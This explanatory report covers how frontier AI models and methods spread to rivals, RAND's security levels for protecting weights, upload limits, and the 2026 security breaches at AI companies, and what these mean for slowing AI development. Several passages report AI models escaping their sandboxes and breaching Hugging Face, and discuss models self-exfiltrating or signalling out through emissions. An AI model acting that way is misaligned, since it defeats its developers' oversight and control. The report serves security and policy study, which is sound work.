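# Can frontier AI models be kept from spreading to rivals, and what does that mean for slowing AI development?

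## What does it mean for an AI model to spread, and why does that bear on slowing down?

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their day. A small number of companies, most of them in the United States and China, build them and sell access to them or keep them for internal use. Diffusion is the spread of such a model, or of its abilities, beyond its developer, whether by theft, copying, publication or independent rebuilding. People concerned about trade secrets or misuse have worried about diffusion for years. In 2026 it also became tied to the question of whether anybody can slow AI development down without falling too far behind rivals.

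Some of the people who build the models are now asking for that option too. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement asking the US government to support work on tools for deliberately pacing AI progress. They were concerned about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems, which then do the same, perhaps faster than anyone can understand or control the results. They also wrote that every company and country is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) describes the dilemma as a choice between slowing down, which risks falling behind, and pressing ahead, which risks losing control. How much a developer risks by slowing down depends on how far ahead it is and whether rivals can get hold of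 what it has built.

### Why a model that cost a fortune can be copied

An AI model of this kind is a neural network, made of layers of simple processing units joined by a very large number of connections. Each connection has a strength, stored as a number, and these numbers are the model's weights. During training, the developer feeds the network examples, and an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to reduce its errors. The model's abilities come from this process rather than from hand-written instructions, and they are stored in the weights.

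Developing a leading AI system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to an international scientific assessment of AI by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026). They describe the first stage, pre-training, as a run of weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. In post-training, which follows, people rate the model's answers, automatic checks mark its mathematics and code, and the developer adjusts the weights again.

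Using the finished model (called inference) also takes chips, though far fewer for any one user than training does. Newer "reasoning" models need more chips than older ones because they work through a problem in many written steps before they answer. Serving millions of customers, or running thousands of copies as automated researchers, still requires a data centre.

Copying a model takes none of this. Situational Awareness' *Lock down the labs*, an early and influential warning about security at AI companies, describes a model as "just a large file of numbers on a server". Security researchers at RAND, an American research organisation, call these numbers, the model's weights, a developer's "crown jewels" because they are the product of all its spending on data, algorithms and compute. A model, like a feature film, costs a great deal to make and almost nothing to copy. But unlike a pirated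 film, which anyone with a screen can watch, a pirated frontier model is of little use without a lot of hardware.

### Four ways for a model's abilities to spread

The most direct way for a model to spread is theft of its weights. An intruder, or an employee with access, copies the file to a machine outside the company. Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed case as of December 2025. A thief would have the model's full ability at once, without paying to train it, and could strip out the developer's safeguards. The thief would still need chips to run it widely, and would lack the code, data and experience that went into making it. A stolen model also falls behind once the developer trains a better one. If the developer has stopped training, though, the stolen model stays current, so theft can do more damage during a slowdown than during a race.

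Methods can leak without the model. Algorithmic insight, meaning the knowledge of how to train or run a model well, is held in code, documents and people's memories. *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, recounts how a Google engineer left the company with over 500 documents on chip design. Those documents concerned hardware, but a training recipe can be taken the same way, or remembered by a researcher who changes jobs. Whoever takes it gets no working model and has to supply the chips, the data and the months of training. But they can use a good method for many models, including ones that its inventor has not built yet.

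Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, usually stronger model, the teacher. Bengio and colleagues give the example of the Chinese developer DeepSeek, which used reasoning written out by its model R1 to fine-tune other models, including DeepSeek-V3. The fine-tuning reportedly cost about $10,000, not counting V3's pre-training. DeepSeek used its own models, but a rival could do the same without a break-in by collecting another company's outputs through an ordinary paid account. The student gains part of the teacher's ability at low cost, but it needs a decent base model to start from and can learn only from outputs that the teacher's users can see.

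Finally, a rival can reach the same ability through its own work, or somebody can give the ability away, and security on the leader's own servers can't prevent either. In 2025, for example, Google and OpenAI, two well-funded developers pursuing the same goal, both had models that solved International Mathematical Olympiad problems at gold-medal level. A developer that rebuilds a model ends up with everything the original developer has, including the know-how, but has to spend the time and money to get there. Open release is quicker for the recipient. Anyone may download the weights of an open-weight model, so the recipient gets roughly what a thief would get, the weights but not necessarily the chips or the training methods, without breaking the law.

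Withholding a model from the public closes only some of these routes. AI companies appear to use their best models internally for weeks to months before release, according to *Should we pace AI self-improvement*, by Fist and Khan of the Institute for Progress, a policy think tank. During that time, outside customers cannot distil the model because they cannot query it, but it can still be stolen.

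### Competitors and states

A commercial competitor usually catches up through distillation, hiring and its own research, since it could be taken to court for outright theft. Once it catches up, it takes customers and revenue, and it becomes one more frontier developer whose cooperation any slowdown would need. Competitors are easier to deal with in one respect, because a government can bind all the companies on its territory with a single rule.

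No such rule binds a foreign state, which can use an intelligence service to steal a model and may want it for military purposes. The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI industry secure unreleased models is a national security priority* says the main danger is the theft of unreleased models, because China could use them to strengthen its armed forces and economy. Security that keeps out a criminal may not stop a state, so RAND's scale of security levels runs from SL1, which protects against amateurs, to SL5, which protects against the top-priority operations of the most capable states.

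Another reason to stay ahead of a state is defensive. Transformer's *The many contradictions of Jensen Huang* argues that even a brief American lead gives the government and companies time to strengthen their defences before dangerous abilities spread. Since Chinese developers often release their models' weights, that time would also help defend against criminals and terrorists.

The two kinds of recipient overlap, because a state can give what it steals to its own companies. They should still be considered separately, because if every American company agreed to slow down, none would have to fear losing ground to the others, but all could still fear losing ground to China. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that American companies have both fears and that policymakers share the fear of China.

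### Leads and kinds of slowdown

A lead is the time a follower needs to reach the leader's present ability, usually given in months. Safety researchers often treat it as time the leader can use to make its systems safe. In *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, Greenblatt (2025) sorts strategies partly by how much time is available for this work, and suggests that a leading company might have two to nine months if it acted alone, or one to three years if the US government secured the lead for it.

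Pacing means deliberately running frontier research below its top speed without stopping it. Daniel Eth, whose comparison appears in TheZvi's *The Pacing of the Frontier*, likens a pause to stepping on a car's brakes and pacing to declining to bolt on a rocket engine. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, uses the word in much the same sense in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He wants companies to keep training models but take enough time to align and safeguard them, with outside evaluators confirming that they have. Fist and Khan find the term vague and propose a narrower version, in which people identify which kinds of automated AI research carry severe risks, set thresholds, and steer researchers and compute towards other work.

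In a unilateral pause, one developer or country halts capability work without a matching promise from others. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reported a case in August in which OpenAI paused frontier training efforts and moved resources towards safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. ABC News' *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack* (2026) describes the same event as a pause of some training, so such a pause can be partial.

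In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic grants that one lab could pause immediately, but expects this mainly to change who leads. Paul Christiano, a leading alignment researcher, is more hopeful about acting alone. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), he says he thinks developers can do a lot by themselves, including slowing down, and can lay the groundwork for the national and international coordination he also considers necessary.

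A conditional pause begins or continues only if others also stop. Anthropic has taken a position like this. It expects it would slow down or temporarily pause if other developers at or near the frontier did so too, and if each could verify that the others had. Anthropic has not pledged to do this, and the means of verification do not yet exist. In November, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, called stopping or pausing AI development infeasible and undesirable but still argued for a slower pace, which is only barely compatible with Anthropic's position.

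In a coordinated slowdown, several developers or governments restrain AI development under shared terms. This is the usual answer to what Axios calls a prisoner's dilemma, in which everyone might be safer if all slowed down, but whoever slows alone stands to lose. Anthropic lists what the terms would have to settle, including what triggers the slowdown, what lifts it and who adjudicates.

### The argument from leaks

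Put together, these ideas give the main reason for thinking that diffusion limits anyone's freedom to slow down:

1. A developer that slows down alone spends its lead, because rivals come closer in the meantime.
2. Once the lead is gone, further delay by that developer no longer holds back the frontier. Somebody else sets the pace, possibly somebody less careful.
3. Diffusion shortens the lead. Distillation and leaked methods can take months off it, and theft of the newest weights could remove most of it at once.
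4. The case for slowing down is strongest when a model has become alarmingly capable, and that is also the model that rivals most want to take.
5. So a developer that cannot contain its model may be unable to slow down when it most needs to.

Christiano described a version of this to Patel (*Paul Christiano*, 2026) in which the leak happens just as a developer tries to hold back a very powerful system.

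A simple calculation illustrates the first three steps. Suppose the leader and follower travel the same path, and the leader is *L* months ahead. If the leader slows to a fraction *s* of full speed while the follower continues at full speed, the gap closes by 1 − *s* months every month, and the follower catches up after *L*/(1 − *s*) months. With a six-month lead, the leader can stop completely (*s* = 0) for six months or run at half speed (*s* = 0.5) for twelve. At half speed it still makes six months' worth of progress in those twelve months, so either choice delays the next stage of AI by six months, and half speed only spreads the delay over a longer period. If leaks have already cut the lead to two months, the leader acting alone can delay the next stage by at most two months.

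A follower that has been learning from the leader's releases may slow down once the leader has nothing new to release, and the lead would then last longer than the formula gives.

The argument also depends on premises that could be false. It holds only if rivals carry on while the leader slows, which an agreement might change. Leads also have to be short enough for a few lost months to matter, and whoever takes a model or a method needs the chips to make real use of it. The extra time has to be worth having, too. Amodei thinks that slowing down made little sense in 2023, when researchers could learn little about the dangers from such weak models, but that another year or two now could greatly reduce the risk. Someone who doubts that safety researchers would use the time well has less reason to mind losing it.

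Better containment, the obvious remedy, may have a drawback. *Increasing model weight security might incentivize racing* suggests that winning is worth less if a loser can steal the winner's weights, so good security could make the race more tempting. It presents this as one plausible effect and does not claim that security does harm on balance. All of this assumes that containment is possible, and that a company can protect a file its own staff and servers use every day from a state that badly wants it.

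## What would it take to stop a state from stealing a model?

Most people who discuss this question use terms that RAND introduced in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024). The researchers interviewed 32 experts, including government security specialists and senior staff at frontier AI companies, about how someone might steal a model's weights and what would stop them. They identified 38 attack vectors, or ways of getting at the weights, and five classes of attacker, one for each security level from SL1 to SL5.

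### The ways in

The 38 attack vectors fall into nine categories, four of which cover ordinary digital break-ins. An attacker can exploit a software flaw to run code on the developer's machines, steal an employee's login, defeat the system that checks logins, or bypass that system, for example by finding a less carefully guarded copy of the weights. A fifth category is specific to AI and includes distillation and tampering with machine-learning software. The other four cover access to isolated networks, physical intrusion, attacks through suppliers, and bribing, extorting or planting staff. The list extends to armed break-ins and military takeover.

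Attackers have already used the vast majority of these methods against real systems. RAND's experts rated how feasible each method was for each class of attacker, and found eight that were probably beyond criminals and insiders but within reach of states. A company that has planned only for criminals may have no defence against those eight. Strength in one category also doesn't make up for weakness in another, since even perfectly secure software wouldn't protect against a bribed engineer.

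The ratings are for a single operation, but a state can try more than once. If each attempt had an independent 10% chance of success, the chance that at least one of five attempts would succeed is about 41%. RAND also suspects that its list understates the danger, because most advanced intrusions go unnoticed for years and many never become public.

### What each level adds

Each security level includes all the measures in the levels below it. RAND offers these measures as rough benchmarks rather than as a standard that companies can certify against.

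| Level | Attacker it should stop | Main additions |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who try many targets at random | Multifactor authentication, regular software updates, a reputable cloud provider |
| SL2 | Professionals making a moderate effort | Encrypted weights on servers only, a record of every copy, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Very limited access to the weights, through software that makes copying hard; monitoring of insiders |
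| SL4 | Routine operations by leading intelligence agencies | Isolated storage, hardware limits on outgoing data, specialised hardware at every external connection |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network, supervision of everyone who enters, only the most trusted suppliers |

SL1 and SL2 mostly require a company to apply ordinary security measures thoroughly, and the experts largely agreed on what those measures are. SL2 doesn't cover insiders, although they are one of the biggest risks to a company at that level. At SL3, the company has to assume that the attacker starts with an unexpected advantage, such as an employee's access or a zero-day (a software flaw its maker doesn't yet know about). Any one barrier may therefore fail, so RAND asks for two independent layers of security at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5.

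At SL4, security starts to seriously interfere with work. The developer stops trusting ordinary software and general-purpose hardware at critical points, and strips its systems down until people can check them, often by hand. It also adopts confidential computing, in which the processor decrypts the weights only inside a protected area that the rest of the machine can't read. The experts overwhelmingly agreed that this was the right next step, though in mid-2024 the technology wasn't ready for everyday use.

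SL5 is meant to stop a state that wants the model badly enough to make stealing it a top priority. Leading agencies can mount more than a hundred operations a year of the kind that SL4 should stop, but only a handful of the kind SL5 is meant for. RAND says only that an SL5 system "could plausibly be claimed to thwart most" of that handful. In 2024 it thought that SL5 was not yet achievable, and that developers would probably need help from national security agencies to achieve it.

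### SL5 in a working company

In *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) have since tried to work out what SL5 would mean in practice. They belong to the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit project of engineers from AI companies, government security specialists and data-centre operators. They assume an attacker comparable to 1,000 experts working for years with up to $1 billion, using techniques years ahead of public knowledge and access that a state has built up over decades. The March 2026 draft covers only measures that a company has to start preparing years in advance.

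The draft considers a company that is close to automating its own AI research, so its best model is worth more inside the company than as a product. That makes it reasonable to cut the model off from the internet. In the proposed design, all work on protected models takes place on a network with no outside connection. Inside this network are smaller "weight enclaves", each in a single building, which hold the weights and any system that needs direct access to them. Only tested and cryptographically signed code runs in an enclave, so researchers write and try out code on the wider secure network, where AI models can also run experiments in confined environments.

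The buildings follow the US government's rules for rooms where people handle its most sensitive intelligence. They have unbroken walls, floors and ceilings, no wireless devices, and double doors that stop anyone from following someone else in. Shielding blocks the electromagnetic signals that computers give off, which a spy could use to reconstruct information. The server racks in an enclave have their own shielding, partly because an advanced model might learn to send messages through these signals.

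Only staff with the highest of five clearance levels may enter unescorted, and two of them must be present at all times. But a private company can't investigate its employees as thoroughly as a government can, and Thiergart and colleagues are unsure whether private vetting would ever be good enough for SL5.

Suitable chips aren't on sale yet. An SL5 chip would decrypt the weights only inside itself, block the host computer from reading its memory, encrypt its traffic with other chips and resist physical tampering. NVIDIA's Blackwell chips still rely on the host's processor for some of this, and chipmakers don't claim that their confidential computing withstands physical attacks. Designers have to build in such features before production begins, so a company that wants them must ask years ahead. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) notes that a secure facility made from existing components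 could have Chinese backdoors from the start. It adds that much of the world's AI chip fabrication and packaging takes place in Taiwan, and that moving these supply chains to the United States would take years.

Companies would probably find the effect on research speed hardest to accept. Lisa Thiergart, who co-leads the task force, argued in *Security* that government methods would not transfer well. Official clearances take too long, many key researchers aren't US citizens, strict compartments between teams would reduce productivity too much, and few engineers would agree to live beside a data centre in the desert. The draft therefore allows secure offices in places such as San Francisco, with encrypted links to the data centres.

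It makes no such allowance for large transfers of weights. The enclaves are not allowed to connect to each other directly over a network, and anything above the data limit has to travel on encrypted drives. Developers who want to train one model across several sites may be unable to, or may have to rely on something like a daily delivery of drives. Thiergart and colleagues list this as one of their main unsolved problems. A related one is whether a company could sell access to a model at SL5 at all. If it couldn't, SL5 would suit a model the company is withholding from the public much better than one it depends on for revenue.

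### Making the file too big to leave

A limit on outgoing data can work even after an attacker has broken in, because frontier models are unusually large. A model with a trillion parameters, each stored in one byte, takes up one terabyte. Copying it out over a connection of 100 megabits a second would take about 22 hours. If the hardware let out only one gigabyte a day, it would take 1,000 days.

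More generally, the theft takes *S*/(*k* × *c* × *f*) days, where *S* is the file's size, *c* is the daily limit, *k* is the factor by which the thief can compress the file, and *f* is the share of the outgoing data that the thief controls. Fourfold compression would reduce the 1,000 days to 250. But a thief who could hijack only a tenth of the traffic unnoticed would need 2,500 days even with that compression.

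The same limit applies to the answers sent to legitimate users. In *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* (Redwood Research, 2024), Ryan Greenblatt suggests keeping copies of a weaker model inside and outside the secure data centre. The weaker model can predict most of what the stronger one will write, so the data centre needs to send out only the differences. In a small experiment, this reduced the data sent to less than one bit per token (a word or part of a word), and Greenblatt thought a tenth of a bit might be possible.

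OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, had said by then that the company was generating about 100 billion words a day, or roughly 133 billion tokens. If one protected model produced all of them at one bit each, the data centre would have to send out 17 gigabytes a day, and a thief who captured all of it would have the terabyte in 60 days. At a tenth of a bit per token, the theft would take 600 days. The limit on outgoing data can therefore be much tighter for a model that only a few hundred researchers use than for a popular product.

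A later paper, *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026), proposes that the strongest model only answer a weaker model's questions in a few bits, while the weaker model writes the full text for the user. Developers already use simpler versions of this idea. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) reports that Anthropic limits outgoing data to protect its weights.

Opinions differ on how well upload limits work. RAND's experts debated them heatedly. Some called them extremely useful and said they would barely affect legitimate users, while others called them ineffective and harmful to those users. Greenblatt, who is not a security expert, gave a 25% chance that upload limits could cheaply force thieves to break into the building, and a 60% chance that they would at least be a useful line of defence. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026) ranks strict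 upload limits among the most straightforward and effective defences, even though compression reduces the amount of data a thief has to upload.

The limit doesn't stop someone from walking out with a drive or drilling through the wall. An intruder could also leave the weights where they are and secretly run the model on the developer's chips. Redwood Research considers this much less bad than losing the file, but it could still do great harm. Smaller models are harder to protect with a limit because they have smaller files and often more users. A training method may fit in a few lines of code, which is too little data for any practical limit to block.

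### Time, money and the threat of retaliation

*AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) estimates that companies could reach SL3 in about a year and SL4 in two to three if they pay for it themselves. SL5 would take active help from national security agencies and at least five years, which means 2031 at the earliest, counting from the paper's publication in July 2026. The SL5 Task Force wants companies to be able, by 2028 or 2029, to switch to SL5 within six months of deciding to. Even this may be too late, since OpenAI has said that it expects to have automated researchers by 2028. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* accepts that, on the current path, SL5 will probably arrive after AI research has been automated.

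Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* is more optimistic about how long this would take, and proposes a national effort lasting two to three years. The government would own the full-scale facilities, which would cost tens of billions of dollars. Nevo suggests starting with small prototypes that can run models but not train them. In an emergency, these could house a model that turns out, after training, to be too dangerous to let anyone steal. Such a prototype might be enough for a developer that wants to slow down, because the developer would need to secure only one finished model rather than a whole research programme.

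IAPS, a think tank, notes in *Accelerating AI Data Center Security* that security features are cheaper to include during construction and sometimes can't be added afterwards. Companies are building data centres at record speed, and IAPS doesn't expect these to withstand advanced state attacks. Nevo says companies underinvest in security because they bear only part of the harm from a theft, and because a company that spends heavily on it when its competitors don't falls behind them.

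Gekker and colleagues drew on more than 20 experts to rank recommendations for the field. The experts rated a national strategy to deter theft and sabotage as most important, followed by better sharing of information about threats and incidents, rules for what AI agents may access, and confidential computing. Partnerships between companies and government and a tamper-proof hardware module for holding weights ranked lower. A shared library of security guidance ranked first for cost-effectiveness, and deterrence was not in the top ten. Some of the authors work for Irregular, which sells security testing to AI developers but does not sell deterrence, and they disclose that several recommendations could bring it business.

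A government can try to deter theft by threatening the thief with sanctions, diplomatic measures or other penalties. Gekker and colleagues envisage a detailed, mostly classified plan and a short public warning. They argue that adversaries may currently see little risk in stealing from American AI companies, because the United States has never said how it would respond. A deterrence policy would need no new technology, so the government could have one long before anyone finishes an SL5 data centre.

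A threat of this kind might not achieve much by itself. The government can't punish a theft until it notices it, and noticing may take years. It can usually work out who was responsible but often can't prove it in public. Adversaries can also learn from a public warning which assets matter most and may be vulnerable. And a state that believed a model would decide the balance of power might accept sanctions to get it. Deterrence would probably do more to reduce the number of ordinary attempts than to stop the kind of attempt SL5 is meant to withstand.

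### Could any of this be enough?

RAND's experts disagreed more about the higher security levels. Some thought SL3 measures would keep out every attacker, while others claimed that no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. They also disagreed about how many people should have access to the weights. Some insisted on a few dozen at most, while others thought such a drastic cut was unnecessary or unworkable.

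Those who think SL5 is worth pursuing usually aim only to make a state's top-priority operation likely to fail for a couple of years. They have some reason for hope because the model file is huge, most employees can work without ever being able to copy it, and the developer can design the building, the network and eventually the chips around it.

Sceptics answer that weights are harder to protect than a document in a safe, because the company uses them all day, the chips have to decrypt them to do any work, and maintenance technicians need physical access to the machines. US intelligence agencies have had severe breaches despite having far more practice at keeping secrets than any AI company. Other sceptics doubt that any company would accept the necessary measures. They think a company that really isolated its systems and replaced its suppliers would nearly have to stop work, and a competitor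 that hadn't done so would take the lead. Some of them would rather prepare for what happens after a theft.

The sceptics have a good case that protection can't be permanent, but a slowdown doesn't need it to be. A developer trying to use a six-month lead needs to stop thieves for about that long, so a defence that would probably hold for two years would be very valuable. The objection about competitors applies fully to a company that is still racing, but a developer that is slowing down has already decided to give up some research speed, so the loss would matter less. It would still have to do its safety research under the same restrictions, though, and put the defences in place before the slowdown began.

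### When AI looks for the flaws

RAND rated attackers on what they could do in 2024, and AI has since become much better at finding the software flaws that many break-ins depend on. Thiergart described an early example in May 2025, when somebody used OpenAI's o3 model to find a previously unknown flaw (a zero-day) in the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that many servers run on. States have long had an advantage because they could afford to find and stockpile such flaws. If AI lets criminals build stockpiles too, a company that has carried out every SL3 measure may no longer be safe from the attackers those measures were meant to stop.

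For a while, AI will probably help attackers more than defenders, at least against the large, untidy systems that most companies have. Defenders can search their own code with the same models attackers use, and can start before anyone else sees it, but they then have to repair each flaw everywhere it occurs. Nevo worries that attackers will exploit new tools immediately while defenders are still evaluating them and getting approval. The codebases of leading AI companies can run to billions of lines, and Gekker and colleagues add that AI-written code may introduce flaws faster than reviewers can catch them.

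A weight enclave is easier to defend because it runs a small amount of approved software, which people and AI systems could examine line by line. Nevo also wants the US government to fund easier methods of formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a program behaves as its specification requires. If the specification is right and the hardware is sound, verified software would have no flaws for an attacker's AI to find. Limits on outgoing data also help, because they can hold even if the company's servers have undiscovered flaws. With these defenses in place, an attacker would have to rely more on people, suppliers and physical access, though AI also makes it easier to deceive people.

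Using AI for defence creates a weakness, because text or code from outside may contain hidden instructions meant to mislead a model that is reviewing software. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can yet reliably detect such instructions when a skilled attacker has prepared them. The protected model might also try to copy itself out of the building. Many defences against spies would help prevent that, but the current draft of the standard has no measures specifically for a model that works against its owners.

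## How well guarded are the leading models, and can one company make up for another's leak?

No theft of a frontier model's weights was publicly known when Bengio and colleagues finished their assessment in December 2025. In the main security incidents of 2026, outsiders got into OpenAI's code repository, found Anthropic's draft announcements and used a model that Anthropic was withholding from the public, but the reports don't mention anyone getting weights.

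The absence of known thefts offers little reassurance, because advanced intrusions can go unnoticed for years. A company that does notice one may keep quiet to avoid alarming customers and investors, and a state that has stolen a model has good reason to run it in secret. Even harmless incidents can take a while to become public. Hacktron, a small security company, got into OpenAI's systems in July 2026, and the press reported it in mid-September.

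Suppose someone thinks there is a 20% chance that a state has already stolen a frontier model, and that such a theft would have had a 25% chance of becoming public by now. Hearing of no theft should lower their estimate only to about 16%. If the chance of a theft becoming public were 90%, their estimate should fall to about 2%. So the lack of reported thefts is weak evidence that none has happened, unless we have good reason to think that companies detect thefts and admit to them.

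States may also not have tried very hard to steal models yet, because a stolen model soon goes out of date while developers are racing. Defences that have held so far might fail during a slowdown, when a stolen model would stay valuable for longer.

### What outsiders reached in 2026

The Hacktron case is the best documented. Its three researchers were working under OpenAI's bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders to find and report security flaws. They began with OpenAI's public discussion forum, which ran on software from another company, Discourse. According to Deutscher (2026), in *Cybersecurity researchers gain access to OpenAI's GitHub repository using Claude*, Discourse relied on an image-processing tool with a flaw that the tool's developers had fixed about a year earlier, but Discourse hadn't installed the fix. A second flaw, in OpenAI's own login system, let the researchers take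 over the ChatGPT accounts of people who had signed in to the forum. One of them was an OpenAI employee whose account had access to the company's main code repository.

Plumb (2026), in *Monorepos make coding agents more useful*, reports that the researchers used Anthropic's Claude models to help with the break-in and got from the first flaw to the repository in less than 72 hours. They proposed one harmless edit to prove they had been there, then stopped. OpenAI fixed its flaw within about 14 hours of hearing about it.

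Accounts differ on how much the researchers saw. Plumb writes that they stopped short of reading source code. 张, relaying the Wall Street Journal in *3个人+Claude，攻进OpenAI核心代码库！AI正在降低黑客门槛*, writes that they opened some files and stopped when they realised the contents might be sensitive. OpenAI says its review found only limited reading of code changes and of information about the repository. People familiar with the repository told the Journal that it held methods for making OpenAI's models faster and more efficient, but no weights.

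OpenAI paid Hacktron $6,500. One of the three researchers described the group as ordinary people with Claude and Codex subscriptions, and thought other attackers were probably more capable. State hackers would have had no reason to stop at the repository, and they wouldn't have told OpenAI about the breach. But Hacktron never tested whether it could get further, so the case doesn't show that attackers could have reached the weights.

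The way OpenAI stored its code made the break-in more serious. AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026), a Reuters story, reports that the company kept most of its code in a single repository, where anyone with access could see details of many projects unrelated to their own work. The repository's size and complexity may once have deterred intruders, but an AI agent can now search it quickly. OpenAI replied that it keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate repositories with strict access controls.

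Anthropic's lapses in 2026 were less technical. In March, Fortune found draft blog posts about an unannounced model, Claude Mythos, in a database Anthropic had left open to the public. The drafts revealed that the model existed but not how to build it. Around the same time, Anthropic accidentally published the source code of Claude Code, its programming tool. That code surrounds the model and gives it instructions, so whoever copied it got some useful engineering but not the weights or the training methods.

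A third lapse involved Mythos itself. Anthropic had decided not to release it to the public because it was so good at finding software flaws, and had given access only to selected companies. On the day of the announcement in April, according to Bloomberg News, a few members of a private online chat group also gained access. They used details from a data breach at Mercor, a company that recruits experts to help train AI models. They could put questions to the model but had no copy of it, so Anthropic could in principle cut off their access. But its restrictions on who could use the model had failed on the first day, partly because of another company's mistake.

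In July, models that OpenAI was testing also caused a breach without any human intruder. They escaped their test environment and broke into parts of the AI platform Hugging Face, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models*.

It makes sense that code and documents have leaked before weights. Mythos has about 8 trillion parameters, according to industry estimates reported by the Financial Times, so its weights would be a very large file to smuggle out, whereas a draft announcement fits in an email. Many more employees also need to read code and documents for their work than need access to weights.

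### Spies in the office

In October, federal prosecutors charged an OpenAI engineer, a Saudi national, with hiding an audio recorder in an executive conference room. ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026) reports that officials believe he wanted to capture sensitive conversations about the company's technology. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Employee Charged Over Hidden Recording Device* (2026) adds that OpenAI staff found the device plugged into the back of a television about two days after he allegedly installed it. Its contents were encrypted. The engineer had worked at OpenAI for over a year but had no permission to enter the room.

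AsiaOne reports that he was in regular contact with a Saudi royal who was trying to recruit him for a new AI venture. He also allegedly used an AI tool meant for staff to find out which executives were likely to meet Saudi ministers. Prosecutors have yet to prove any of this in court, and the published allegations don't include taking weights or code. If the allegations are true, the company's defences against outsiders would not have stopped him, because he already worked there.

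In a similar earlier case, US prosecutors alleged that a Google engineer who took AI trade secrets had secretly worked for two companies in China while Google still employed him (US Department of Justice, *Chinese National Residing in California Arrested for Theft*).

Such attempts are becoming more common. IANS's *US AI firms face growing spy threat* (2026), relaying a New York Times investigation, reports that Russia, Persian Gulf states and corporate competitors, as well as China, are trying to get technology from AI companies. The best-known case of the autumn involves Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, and a businesswoman whom American officials believe to be a Chinese intelligence asset. China's foreign ministry calls the allegation unsubstantiated, and Huang has told Congress that he doesn't believe it. The case has made companies more nervous about spies, but because it involves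 a chip supplier, it is little evidence of how well anyone guards a model.

The companies have started to respond. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) summarises a Financial Times report that OpenAI has hired from the CIA and closed off parts of its offices. Anthropic has recruited former intelligence staff to watch for risks among its employees. Meta keeps its main AI laboratory in a building that other staff can't enter, and even senior vice-presidents need approval to visit. In a filing before its stock-market listing, Anthropic told investors that people using false identities had applied for jobs there and that it expected more such applications. РБК's *BI рассказал о «шпиономании» в Кремниевой долине* (2026), relaying Business Insider, reports that technology companies have doubled their hiring of counter-intelligence specialists and that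 distrust among colleagues has grown.

OpenAI also moved a quarter of its production engineers to security work in August, according to AsiaOne's sources. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Details Security Sprint as Reuters Reports Earlier Staff Warnings* (2026) describes a security sprint with outside researchers that the company announced in November. These efforts are substantial, but they came late. AsiaOne's sources say employees had been warning OpenAI's leaders about lax security since before ChatGPT came out in 2022, and that some concluded management cared more about keeping up with competitors. OpenAI says it invests heavily in security and that its recent actions show the programme working.

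### What the companies promise

Bengio and colleagues counted twelve companies that published or updated safety frameworks in 2025. These documents explain how a developer plans to manage risks as its models become more capable. Most of the commitments are voluntary, although a few jurisdictions have begun to make some of them law. The 2025 frameworks of five leading developers differ considerably on which attackers the model weights should be protected from.

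The security standard Anthropic adopted in May 2025 for its more dangerous models is meant to protect against criminal groups, corporate spies and most insiders, but not against the most sophisticated insiders or governments that single the company out and attack it with new methods. xAI's framework of August 2025 aims to stop motivated attackers who don't work for a government. Both companies were therefore promising something close to SL3.

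Google DeepMind used RAND's scale directly, recommending SL2 for models that could give serious help with, for example, biological weapons, SL3 for models that could greatly speed up AI research, and SL4 for models that could automate it. OpenAI's April 2025 framework called for stronger security as models pass certain ability thresholds, but didn't tie it to RAND's levels. Meta said it would restrict a model in its highest risk category to a small number of experts and protect it from theft as far as was technically feasible and commercially practicable, though the commercial condition could excuse weak security.

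None of the five set SL5 as a target. That matters most for a model that can automate AI research, because a state might well make stealing it a top priority, and even DeepMind's SL4 is only supposed to stop routine operations by such states. The promises also mainly cover weights, whereas the Hacktron researchers reached code. Outsiders usually can't check whether a company has kept its promises. For instance, OpenAI's *Security on the path to AGI* predicts more numerous and persistent adversaries as AI advances, but a competitor can't judge from that how good OpenAI's defences are.

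Two of the frameworks also let a company's precautions depend on what other companies do. DeepMind recommended its security levels to the whole industry, because protecting its own models would do society little good if other developers left theirs exposed. It said its own adoption of the levels might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. OpenAI reserved the right to adjust its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. A careless company can therefore do harm even if nobody steals anything from it, because it gives others a reason to lower their standards.

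### Why one leak can be enough

A company that slows down and guards its own model perfectly can still lose its lead if somebody steals a similar model from a competitor. If five companies each independently have a 10% chance of leaking a frontier model in a given year, the chance of at least one leak is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%.

The numbers are invented, but they can show where better security would help most:

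| Yearly risk at each company | Chance of at least one leak |
|---|---|
| All five at 10% | 41% |
| One company improves to 5% | 38% |
| One company improves to 0% | 34% |
| Four careful companies at 5%, one careless company at 40% | 51% |
| The four careful companies improve to 0% | 40% |
| Instead, the careless company improves to 20% | 35% |

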